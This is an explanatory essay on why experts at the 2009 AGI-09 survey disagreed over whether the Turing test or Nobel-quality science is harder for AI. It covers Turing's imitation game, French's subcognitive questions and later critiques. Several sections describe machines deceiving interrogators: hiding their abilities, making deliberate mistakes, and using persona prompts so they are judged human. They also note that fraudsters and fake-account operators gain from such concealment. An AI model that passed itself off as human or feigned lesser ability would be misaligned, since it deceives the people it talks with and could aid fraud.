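# Why experts disagree on whether passing the Turing test is harder or easier than producing Nobel-quality science

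## The 2009 survey and the two milestones

The Turing test and Nobel-quality science are two milestones that researchers have used to mark progress towards human-level artificial intelligence (AI). A machine passes the Turing test if people questioning it by text cannot reliably tell it from a human. It does Nobel-quality science if it makes a discovery about as important as those that win Nobel Prizes. Experts disagree about which milestone a machine would reach first, and so about which is harder.

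The disagreement came to light in March 2009, when three researchers surveyed 21 people attending AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that these experts strongly disagreed about when AI would reach key milestones and in what order. In an earlier summary for general readers, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), the three researchers wrote that they were "somewhat surprised" by the order.

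### Who answered, and what they answered

Eleven of the 21 respondents worked or studied at universities: six doctoral students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Six led research, three at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, and the other two were an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research at the time.

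Baum and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, which are structured methods for getting probability estimates from specialists. Their main model was a study of how airborne particles affect the climate. Participants filled in the AGI-09 form on paper, and their responses were not anonymous. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that 18 of the 21 participants answered follow-up questions sent by email.

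The form covered four milestones. As Goertzel and colleagues described them, the first was passing the Turing test, which meant conversing "well enough to pass as a human". The second was solving problems as well as an American third grader, aged eight or nine. The third was doing Nobel-quality scientific work, and the fourth was reaching superhuman intelligence.

For each milestone, participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance that AI would have reached it, along with a best estimate. The published results use the best estimate as the year for a 50% chance. This is reasonable, though *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a review by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, points out that one participant seems to have meant something else by "best". Participants also gave dates on the assumption that AGI research received $100 billion a year (mistyped as $1 billion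 on some forms), which moved their predictions by only a few years.

For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. A median is the middle answer, so about half the group chose a year before 2040 for a 50% chance and about half chose a later one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), gives 50% medians of 2030 for the third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-level research. The median for superhuman AI was also 2045, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018).

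The median date for the Turing test is five years before the one for Nobel-quality science. We can conclude little from that gap, because it is small compared with the 55 years between the 10% and 90% dates for the Turing test alone, and because group medians show almost nothing about how individuals ranked the milestones. Suppose eleven participants had put the Turing test in 2040 and Nobel-quality science in 2045, and the other ten had reversed the dates. The medians would still be 2040 and 2045, even though nearly half the group expected the science first.

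The individual answers are just as inconclusive, because the counts for the different milestones are too close to support any ranking. One of the 21 discussed the summary's chart in a blog post with the same title as the summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). By his reading, 42% of the group (nine people) expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and 38% (eight people) expected one to match a third-grader in the same period. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, counted seven who expected Nobel-level performance within 20 years.

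The experts agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as other milestones. They disagreed on the order of the other three, and Goertzel and colleagues recorded some of their reasons.

One expert thought the Nobel milestone was easier than the Turing test because a machine trying to pass as human must "skillfully hide" its mental superiority. Another said that a machine needs all the same kinds of intelligence to pass the Turing test as to win a Nobel, and must also fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third argued that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

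The third remark was about the school exam. It applies to the Turing test only if a machine can also master open conversation by such means, which needs separate evidence. Baum and colleagues noted that human development might suggest Nobel-quality science is the harder milestone, since people learn to converse long before any of them does great science.

### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer and replaced it with a game he called the imitation game. It has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them questions, for example about the length of their hair, and then decides which of them is the man. The man tries to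 mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help the interrogator answer correctly.

Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's part. Later researchers adopted a version that leaves out the question of sex. The interrogator talks by text to two "witnesses", one human and one machine, and must say which is the human.

This is the three-party form. Two years later, in a radio broadcast, Turing described a simpler two-party form in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and judges whether it is human. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* describes a contest at the University of Reading in October 2008 that used the two-party form in the preliminary round and the three-party form in the final.

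A score means different things in the three-party and two-party forms of the test. In the three-party form, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so an interrogator who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine half the time, which makes 50% a natural benchmark. The two-party form has no such benchmark, because the machine's score depends partly on how suspicious the interrogators are. A machine judged human 60% of the time has done rather well if interrogators judge only 70% of real people to be human, but poorly if they accept nearly everybody. Interrogators in a two-party test also have no human answers to compare with the machine's.

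Turing's paper also contains a prediction that people often mistake for the test itself. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) quotes his prediction that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

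Turing's figures of 30% and five minutes were part of a forecast of how far machines would have come by about the year 2000, and he did not set them as a pass mark. If a machine fools interrogators 30% of the time in the three-party game, they still identify it correctly 70% of the time, so it is not indistinguishable from a person.

People nevertheless came to treat the 30% figure as a threshold. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, defines the Turing test as winning the imitation game at least 30% of the time. The five programs at Reading had the same target. Strickland (2008) reported in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* that none of them reached it, but several came close and every one fooled at least one judge. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet*, which appeared a month after AGI-09, reports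 that a program named Elbot held the record at that time, having fooled three of twelve interrogators. So when the 21 experts answered the survey, simple chatbots were already within a few percentage points of the figure in Turing's forecast, but nobody at the conference would have mistaken them for human-level AI.

### What "Nobel-quality" means

"Nobel-quality" describes the importance of the work, whether or not it wins a prize. An actual prize would be a poor marker of progress because Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery, give the science prizes to people, and have no prize for mathematics. A machine could therefore reach the milestone many years before any prize was awarded, or in a field without a Nobel Prize.

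The Nobel Turing Challenge, launched at a London workshop in 2020, spelled out the idea more fully. The Japanese scientist Hiroaki Kitano formulated its goal as developing AI by 2050 that makes major discoveries with a high degree of autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the reference to the Nobel Prize "symbolic" and requires discoveries of comparable significance.

The Challenge also addresses two questions that the phrase "Nobel-quality scientific work" leaves open. The first is how much of the work the machine must do itself, since a program that makes a decisive calculation for a human team does much less than one that chooses the problem and carries out the research. The Challenge requires documented autonomy and evidence that the machine's contribution caused the result. The second is whether one success is enough. The Challenge looks for success across many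 problems. The AGI-09 experts may have assumed a lower standard on both questions, and an expert who did would give an earlier date.

The two milestones also differ in how success is judged. A machine passes the Turing test by convincing a human interrogator that it is human. A scientific claim has to survive experiment, replication or formal proof, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* regards this as the stronger standard. That does not necessarily make it harder for a machine to meet.

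### Limits of the survey

The sample was small, at 21 people, and Müller and Bostrom list its response rate as unknown. The respondents all came from a conference on building AGI. People who attend such a conference have mostly decided already that AGI is worth trying to build, and AI Impacts judges that the respondents were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about its timing.

Other polls give some idea of the size of that effect. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 voters thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". These voters were far more pessimistic, but their question was also more demanding. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey allows a fairer comparison, because several groups answered the same question about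 machines able to do most human jobs. The median year for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040 among participants in AGI conferences and 2050 among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Only 29 of those 100 authors replied, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a bias of about a decade.

Such a bias matters less for the question of which milestone comes first. An optimist will tend to expect every milestone sooner, and has no obvious reason to shift Nobel-quality science more than the Turing test. The small sample is a bigger problem. Each recorded reason came from a single expert, so the survey is good evidence that some informed people held these views, but not of how many did.

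The ambiguity of the Turing test is more serious because it directly affects which milestone participants put first. When some participants asked which version the form meant, the surveyors told them to assume a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, because chatbots might find ways to game the shorter version. They gave this advice orally and only to those who asked, so the other participants had to make their own assumptions.

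Those assumptions could differ greatly. The expert who wrote *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* had always imagined interrogators who understood psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose a lesser intelligence quickly, and he was among those who thought the Turing test harder than powerful creative thinking. AI Impacts infers from the surveyors' remarks that they had ordinary social conversation in mind, while Müller and Bostrom took them to assume that the test captures all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else. Two experts could agree about what machines can do and still rank the milestones in opposite orders if one pictured a friendly chat and the other an hour with hostile specialists.

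The same ambiguity makes the forecasts hard to score. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which appeared between the group's 10% and 50% dates, reported that interrogators in a three-party test picked the AI model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, the length that the surveyors had told people to disregard.

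## The argument that a machine must hide its abilities

The expert who thought Nobel-quality science the easier milestone argued that it is easier because it is more sophisticated. A machine doing research can use all its abilities, which might include reading ten thousand papers overnight and calculating without error. In the Turing test, those same abilities would reveal that it is a machine. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* quotes the expert as saying that it must therefore "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". A machine could be capable of Nobel-quality research and still fail the Turing test because it did not hide its abilities well enough.

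### What a machine has to hide

Concealment means hiding abilities that would give a machine away. It involves several tasks, some much harder than others. The easiest is slowing down. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes a winner of the Loebner competition, a chatbot contest that began in 1991. The program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Even slowing down requires fitting the delay to the question, because a machine that waits thirty seconds before answering either a long sum or "hello" is as conspicuous as one that never waits.

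The machine must also make mistakes about as often as people do, and of the same kinds. The second requirement is harder to meet. Arithmetic is the clearest illustration, and Turing's own example appears below.

The machine would also have to hide how much it knows. Many people know some Hungarian grammar, the melting point of gallium, or the rules of Ohio probate law, but hardly anyone knows all three. Answering questions on all of them would expose the machine, even though no single answer would, so it has to pretend not to know most of what it knows and choose its gaps sensibly. It may also have to hide how it does things, a problem the AI researcher Donald Michie called "superarticulacy". The cognitive scientist Robert French (2000) gives an example in *The Turing Test*. English speakers asked for the plurals of the invented words "platch", "snorp" and "brell" will say "platchez", "snorps"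 and "brellz" without hesitation, but few could state the rule they followed. A machine working from an explicit rule could state it, and would have to pretend that it couldn't.

The machine must keep up this pretence consistently throughout the test, lying convincingly "over and over again", as French puts it. A witness that needs half a minute to add two numbers cannot then solve a compound-interest problem in two seconds, and one that claims never to have studied chemistry should not correct the interrogator's chemistry ten minutes later.

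Hiding abilities is much harder in a longer test. If each answer independently carried a 5% chance of a slip that exposed the machine, its chance of getting through *n* answers undetected would be 0.95ⁿ. That is about 60% for ten answers, which might fill five minutes, and about 0.2% for the 120 that might fill an hour. These figures are only an illustration, because real slips are not independent and interrogators miss many of them. Still, any of the AGI-09 experts who pictured an hour-long test had good reason to think concealment difficult.

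### Turing's wrong sum

Turing already saw the problem in his 1950 paper. In one of its specimen questions, the witness has to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, as IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* points out.

Turing does not comment on the mistake. IEEE Spectrum's history argues that a brilliant mathematician is unlikely to have left it there by accident, but this is a weak reason to think it was deliberate, since brilliant mathematicians also make arithmetic errors. A later passage in Turing's paper provides a better reason. Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the game would not try to give the right answers, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated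 to confuse the interrogator".

The particular mistake is a good one. Work the sum by columns, as a person would on paper:

- Units: 7 + 4 = 11. Write 1, carry 1.
- Tens: 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. Write 2, carry 1.
- Hundreds: 9 + 7 + 1 = 17. Write 7, carry 1.

Someone who forgets the 1 carried into the hundreds column gets 16 there instead of 17 and writes 6. The other digits come out right, giving a total of 105621. So whether Turing planted the error or made it himself, it is the sort a person makes.

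A program that changed one digit at random would seldom do as well. There are 53 ways to alter a single digit of 105721 and still have a six-digit number, and a forgotten carry accounts for only three of them (105711, 105621 and 104721). People make other slips too, such as misremembering 9 + 7, so a few more would look plausible. But 105729 would look strange, because the mistake is in the units column, where the witness had only to add 7 and 4. One strange answer proves little, but an interrogator who set twenty sums could check whether the mistakes clustered around the carries and grew more common as the sums got longer. Turing himself thought a fault in the machine would probably show itself in "an unsuitable decision as to what sort of a mistake to make".

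### The lying machine and the honest human

The human witness doesn't have to do any of this. In the original game between a man and a woman, Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, call the game "inherently about deception", but only the man has to deceive. In the modern three-party test, the machine must pretend to be human while competing against a person who can answer truthfully.

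French draws the consequence. In the original game both the man and the machine that replaces him are "playing out of character", since each relies on a theory of what women are like. In the modern test only the machine is, and he judges that this almost certainly makes the test harder for it. (He cites an earlier version of Saygin and colleagues' paper here, so these are not two independent opinions.)

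The original game also sets a different standard. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* explains, it compares the machine with a man who is also an impostor. If men pretending to be women fool the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine pretending to be a woman needs to do so in only 30% to match them. In the modern test, a machine must fool the interrogator in 50% of games to be indistinguishable from an honest human.

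Later in the 1950 paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man. Saygin and colleagues read this as a game in which the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman. Neither can then win by being honest, and both can fail by misjudging how a woman would answer. Interrogators might also ask questions that are less likely to expose the machine. Hayes and Ford observe that a judge trying to tell women from men is not looking for differences between women and machines, and may never suspect that one player isn't human.

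That would remove only part of the machine's disadvantage, because the machine has to fake being human as well as being a woman. The man already types at human speed, makes arithmetic mistakes without trying and knows roughly as much as other people do.

A human who answers honestly may still be mistaken for a machine if she doesn't hide her abilities. Hayes and Ford report that some judges in the Loebner competition rated a woman as a machine because she produced long, well-written and informative paragraphs.

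### Is hiding an ability a small addition to having it?

Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would make "a very poor showing", because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He meant this as a possible complaint that the game is unfair to machines, but it also suggests a reply to the concealment argument. The man fails because he lacks an ability he can't fake, while a machine that can add only needs to hide an ability it already has.

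Saygin and colleagues suggest that Turing may have thought of such tricks as "a last retouch" to a program that already handled the more important aspects of human thought. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who recounts the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, notes that these could include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture and vocabulary, and such a pose would excuse a great deal of ignorance.

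If hiding its abilities is only a small final step for a machine, the expert's ordering might be correct but hardly matter, because a machine capable of Nobel-quality science would need perhaps a few more weeks of work to pass the test. The ordering also depends on a machine needing something like Nobel-level ability to hold a convincing conversation. A machine of modest ability would have little to hide besides its fast arithmetic.

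Defenders of the argument can answer that a machine needs knowledge to hide its abilities convincingly. Imitating human arithmetic is harder than switching arithmetic off, because the machine has to know which sums people get wrong, how often and in what way. The same goes for memory, reading speed, spelling and geography. Hayes and Ford illustrate the difficulty with colour words. The linguist Robin Lakoff found that adult American women use a wider range of them than men do, and will typically distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man says "red". A woman does this without thinking, but a man imitating her has to know that women do it, and has to be ready for her to notice his "magenta" and quiz him on colours in front of the judge. A machine has the same problem with every human limit, including those nobody has yet described. Hayes and Ford conclude that passing the test would require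 researchers to build "an artificial con artist".

Interrogators also learn from earlier programs. Some people found Eliza, a simple chatbot from 1966, quite human-like at first, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges were catching programs at the first hint of a resemblance to it. The same process probably hurt the woman who wrote too well, since some judges had come to see fluent, informative prose as mechanical. A machine may therefore need to know what people currently take to be human, as well as what humans' actual limits are.

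This reply is strong when programmers have to write the imitation by hand, as they usually did in 1995, but weaker when machines learn. Turing expected "human fallibility" to arise in a taught machine "in a rather natural way", without special coaching, because learned processes never give completely certain results. He actually wrote that fallibility would be "omitted" in this way, which looks like the opposite of what he meant. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, takes him to mean that the teacher can omit fallibility from the lessons because the machine will pick it up anyway.

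Gonçalves also argues that Turing's test admits only machines that nobody engineered specifically to pass it. That is hard to reconcile with Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine make deliberate mistakes, or with his 1952 radio remark that it could use tricks. But the point about learning does not depend on this claim.

A machine that learns will make mistakes, but not necessarily the ones people make. Saygin and colleagues note that computers sometimes err in ways their programmers can neither foresee nor understand, and such errors would not help a machine pass the test. The kind of mistakes a machine makes depends largely on what it learns from. A large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, learns largely from text written by people, including their muddles, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. To predict this text well,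 it must capture a good deal about which mistakes people make. Training therefore provides much of the knowledge that Hayes and Ford expected someone would have to research.

Developers then train these models further to be accurate and helpful, which makes them less likely to use that knowledge, but instructions can counteract this. Jones and Bergen obtained their 73% from GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, written instructions on what kind of person to play and how to write. Hiding a machine's abilities, at least for a five-minute conversation, now looks much more like a small final adjustment than a research programme.

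### Would anybody pay for it?

In their 2010 summary of the survey, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel wrote, apparently in their own voice rather than quoting an expert, that there is "no compelling reason to spend time and money" on teaching a computer to seem less intelligent than it is. Because the survey asked for dates, an expert who did not think the Turing test was hard might still have given it a late date, expecting that nobody would want to work on it.

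Hayes and Ford had made the same case at greater length. They wrote that there is no shortage of humans, and that the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike us. They compared making a computer feign bad arithmetic to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, likewise argued that computers should interact with humans rather than imitate them. The rewards on offer were small. The Loebner Prize promised $100,000 to the first program to pass an unrestricted test, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky publicly offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to cancel the competition.

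But nobody had to fund the imitation of humans for its own sake. Companies built large language models to draft, translate, answer questions and write code, and the method that worked began with predicting human text. Gonçalves counts it as a scientific discovery that machines can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Engineers got useful flying machines by giving up on copying birds, so the comparison with aeroplanes fails for language machines, which became useful through copying people.

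Companies now also have a commercial reason to make machines hide their abilities. When Google demonstrated its voice assistant Duplex, it spoke with "umms" and "ahhs" that IEEE Spectrum's history describes as hand-coded hesitations, so Google had paid engineers to make a machine sound less fluent than it could. Firms that sell AI companions and role-playing characters have a similar motive, because their customers want conversations that feel human.

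These products benefit from only some kinds of concealment. Someone who talks to an AI companion usually knows that it is software. They may like it to pause, ramble a little and write casually, but they have little use for deliberate arithmetic mistakes or feigned ignorance. Full concealment is most valuable to people who need others to believe they are dealing with a human, such as fraudsters and the operators of fake social media accounts. These people can start from a general-purpose model that someone else has trained, so they do not have to pay for most of the development.

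## The argument that a machine must imitate human quirks

A machine could avoid giving itself away by hiding its strengths, but it would still have to seem human. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* quotes an AGI-09 expert as saying that a machine needs the same types of intelligence to pass the Turing test as to produce Nobel-quality science, "but additionally needs to fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". Traits such as irrationality and emotion mark people as human without making them more capable.

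The remark combines two claims. The first, the containment claim, is that any machine able to pass the Turing test must have the abilities needed for Nobel-quality science. The second is that the machine must also imitate human quirks, which science does not require.

The argument needs both the containment claim and the need to imitate quirks. If the containment claim is true, a machine that passes the test could also do the science, so the test cannot come first. The need to imitate quirks then delays the test by however long that extra work takes. If the containment claim is false, each milestone demands something the other doesn't, and the order depends on which of those takes longer to build. The expert also spoke only of the same *types* of intelligence, which need not mean the same amount, since a chemistry student may well use the same types as a Nobel laureate in chemistry.

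### Quirks that would get in the way of science

One expert in the survey thought it was probably easier to build a machine capable of powerful, creative thinking than one that imitates the many behaviours of a human mind, because many of those behaviours "would actually be hindrances" to Nobel-quality science. He observed that people get bored easily, drift away from a task and care about things like sexual attraction. If he is right, giving a machine these quirks would help it pass the Turing test but make it a worse scientist.

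These traits may not all hinder science. Boredom can make a scientist drop unpromising work, and a wandering mind sometimes finds a useful connection. The argument's bigger weakness is that a machine only has to show the traits while somebody is questioning it. It could work on protein structures for a week without a break, then claim to be bored during a Turing test. Passing the test and doing science conflict only if a machine must have a quirk to show signs of it. That is hard to believe for boredom and lust, since novelists create characters who convincingly show both. But Robert French had already made a similar argument about a less visible human trait, the associations between ideas that people build up by living.

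### French's rating games

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, found two claims in Turing's paper. He accepted the philosophical claim that any machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but rejected the practical claim that researchers could build such a machine in the fairly near future. His argument rests on "subcognitive" questions, which open "a window on low-level (i.e., unconscious) cognitive structure", meaning the network of stronger and weaker associations between concepts in a person's mind.

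French allowed the interrogator to question a sample of people before the test. He assumed that the interrogator, the human witness and the people sampled all share a culture, and that the machine must pass as a member of it. A machine that claimed not to speak English would therefore give itself away at once. He also assumed that no machine in the foreseeable future would fall off bicycles, smell sewage or taste strawberries, though he thought such a machine possible in theory.

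French's first example uses a finding from laboratory psychology that people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator measures people's average recognition times for a list of words. She then gives both witnesses the same task and picks as the human the one whose times are closer to the averages. French argued that programmers could not realistically work out all these associations in advance. People link breaking eggs, setting the oven and taking out a cake partly because they have done them in that order, and they form similar links from countless other routines.

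A critic might call this unfair, because recognition times seem to have little to do with intelligence. French therefore offered questions that look more ordinary. In his Neologism Rating Game, people score invented names from 0 for completely implausible to 10 for completely plausible. His examples include:

- "Flugblogs" for a new Kellogg's cereal
- "Flugblogs" for air-filled bags that people strap to their feet to cross water
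- "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear
- "Flugly" for an accountant in a film starring the comedian W. C. Fields
- "Flugly" for a glamorous film star

French explains that "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a cereal because "flug" reminds people of "thug", "ugly" and "ugh", while "blogs" reminds them of "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" begins with the same syllable but suits a teddy bear because it brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly", and memories of the Ugly Duckling soften even "ugly". A machine cannot look up "Flugblogs" or "Flugly" because neither is a real word. Programmers could poll people about such words and store the answers, but an interrogator can always invent another one.

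The interrogator asks between fifty and a hundred such questions and again picks the witness whose answers are closer to the average. Suppose the human's answer is closer than the machine's on 60% of questions, and each question is independent. The human will win most of the questions about 75% of the time in a set of 11, 93% in a set of 51 and 98% in a set of 101. A machine with nearly human associations might therefore pass as human in a five-minute chat and still fail French's version of the test.

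However, French's scoring rule would fail against a machine that had somehow learned the average human answers. Individual people's answers differ from the average, so the machine's would be closer to it than any human witness's, and the interrogator would pick the machine as the human. A more careful interrogator would also check whether a witness's answers varied from the average as much as a real person's do.

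A variation suggested by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter uses only everyday words. French would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, yet most people make the connection at once. Other examples involve rating purses as weapons and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French concluded that no rule could keep subcognitive questions out of the test, because any question that probes how a witness groups things or draws analogies depends on such associations. Banning them would leave little more than questions like "What is the capital of France?"

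The body matters because it shapes these associations. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience cycling, crawling, wearing long trousers and walking through a crowded hallway very differently, and enough typed questions would reveal the difference. Yet nobody thinks eye position has anything to do with intelligence. French concludes that a computer could pass only if it had acquired adult human intelligence "by experiencing the world as we have". His later paper *Peeking Behind the Screen* describes the test as too hard for any machine that is not a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy of ourselves".

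### The seagull test

French illustrates the point with a parable. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers who cannot agree on a definition of flight decide to certify a machine as able to fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens, however long they watch. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should. But helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, albatrosses and hummingbirds also fail, because the test only detects flight that resembles a Nordic seagull's.

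The inventors of the seagull test never took failure as proof that something can't fly. French objects that a test only seagulls can pass reveals very little about flight in general. Likewise, he thought an extremely intelligent machine could fail the Turing test merely because it did not answer as a human would.

French's paper gives the expert's argument a firmer basis, though he was not writing about Nobel Prizes. He held that all intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations, because analogies depend on one, but that the network need not be human. A machine might see a fruitful analogy between two chemical reactions and have no idea what suits a teddy bear. Turing also expected a thinking machine to differ from a person. In a letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley from about June 1951, he wrote that it would be "another species of the thinking genus". *Turing's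 Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reproduces the letter.

### Scientists who might not pass

People may also be able to do great science without seeming typically human. Three months after the AGI-09 survey, the economist Tyler Cowen and the autism researcher Michelle Dawson argued in *What does the Turing test really mean?* (2009) that many intelligent adults could not pass the test. They suggested that some autistic people would give answers that seemed "off" to the judges. They also pointed out that Turing considered it a "very strong" objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person. He answered only that nobody need worry about this if a machine does pass.

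They suggest that Turing might have failed the test too. His school judged him "ludicrously behind", a BBC producer complained about his hesitant speech, and a commentator compared the transcript of one of his discussions to computer-generated conversation. This evidence is weak because Turing's teachers were not trying to decide whether he was human, hesitant speech might not show up in typed answers, and the commentator's remark was about the whole discussion, which included several other scientists. An odd person may also be much more convincing than a program, since the interrogator is choosing between a human and a machine, not between a typical person and an unusual one.

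Their other cases are actual tests. Cynthia Clay failed one because she knew too much about Shakespeare. She may be the woman whose long, informative paragraphs counted against her in the Loebner competition. In another experiment, psychiatrists tried to distinguish patients diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia from PARRY, a program designed to imitate such patients, and did no better than chance. Cowen and Dawson attribute this partly to the patients' unusual responses. So a machine's chances of passing depend on which human it has to imitate, and it may need fewer ordinary human traits to imitate an unusual person convincingly.

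Hayes and Ford go further and say that half the human population would fail, because the judge must always call one of the two players a machine. But half would fail only if the machine were just as convincing as they were, and then they would lose by chance. If the program were poor, judges would recognise nearly all the people as human.

### A poor goal for research

Hayes and Ford thought the Turing test extremely difficult and allowed that human conversation might always be beyond computers. But their main concern was that the test was a bad goal for AI, partly because it measures only complete success. In the original game, a man who fails to seem feminine in 10% of what he says will almost always lose. A research team may therefore steadily improve its program and see no change in its results. Even a pass is ambiguous, because the judge may have asked the wrong questions.

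They also considered the goal too narrow. A dog would lose every imitation game, yet dogs clearly think, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be an interesting achievement. They expected researchers to learn most about thinking from what human minds have in common with other possible minds. They objected when critics dismissed useful specialised programs as "idiot savants".

Hayes and Ford based their argument on the history of flight. The Wright brothers dealt with lift, stability, control and power-to-weight ratio one at a time, without trying to copy a bird. Researchers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experiment, and could then recognise it in a gull's wing. If intelligence is similar, engineers may find its general principles long before they can reproduce its human details. Hayes and Ford expected that a machine assembled from AI's useful techniques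 would be "both far too good and far too bad" to pass for a person.

This somewhat supports the view that Nobel-quality science will come first. But a poor goal may still be easy to reach, and the comparison with flight applies less well to machines that learn from human writing.

### Dennett's defence of the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the test's difficulty was a strength. His summary of *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 1985) says that people misjudge its scale "by orders of magnitude". The essay aims to show how huge the task is and how unlikely any computer is to succeed. He reasoned that open conversation draws on many other abilities, so a few well-chosen questions can test far more than skill with words. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes his verdict that the test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

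Dennett was defending the unrestricted test, conducted by a capable interrogator. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), an AI mailing list notice about Dennett's essay, lists among the essay's conclusions that "cheapened versions" of the test were everywhere. A machine that passes one of those versions may have shown very little.

Dennett and French agreed that passing the test is enough to show intelligence, and French recommended Dennett's essay as a particularly clear defence of that claim. They differed over whether such a demanding test is useful. Dennett held that Turing meant it as a "conversation-stopper", a challenge hard enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic, and for that purpose it does no harm if some thinking machines fail. Such failures matter more when researchers use the test as a milestone, because they want to know how far machines have come, including machines that think in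 unfamiliar ways.

Dennett's defence only partly supports the containment claim. It gives a reason to expect a machine that passes to have a wide range of abilities, but not to have them at the level of a great scientist. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), he suggests that Turing may have borrowed the test from Descartes, who thought that "even the most stupid men" could hold a sensible conversation. Not everyone who can do that is capable of Nobel-quality science.

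### Can writing carry the associations?

A machine might pick up human associations from text, because people write constantly about teddy bears, film stars and the smell of cut grass. French assumed that a machine could get these associations only by living as a human. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tested whether text could supply them, using a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. He agreed with French that the test was too tied to human intelligence, but disagreed that a machine needed a body to answer French's questions.

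Turney's method measures how often words occur near each other. To judge "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, he took the pages that contained both "teddy" and "bear" and calculated the share on which "bear" appeared within ten words of a term beginning with "Flu". He did the same for an actress, using "glamorous" as the context word, and for an accountant, using "movie". He then converted the three shares to a scale from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. He fixed the method in advance and allowed himself one attempt at each question, to avoid adjusting the method until it gave the answers he wanted.

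| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a nearby "Flu" term | Pages searched | Share | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.008% | 1 |
| an accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.018% | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.083% | 10 |

The order matches French's, although he would probably have rated the accountant higher. Turney reports that French seemed to agree that the program's answers were human-like.

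The result is weaker than it looks. The actress's score rests on a single page and the accountant's on four. The scale always produces one rating of 1 and one of 10, whatever the search finds, and ranking the three at random would give the right order one time in six. The search pattern also matches "Fluffy", which may explain much of the teddy bear's high score. Turney himself decided how to turn each question into a search, assuming that a machine could already imitate that kind of conscious reasoning.

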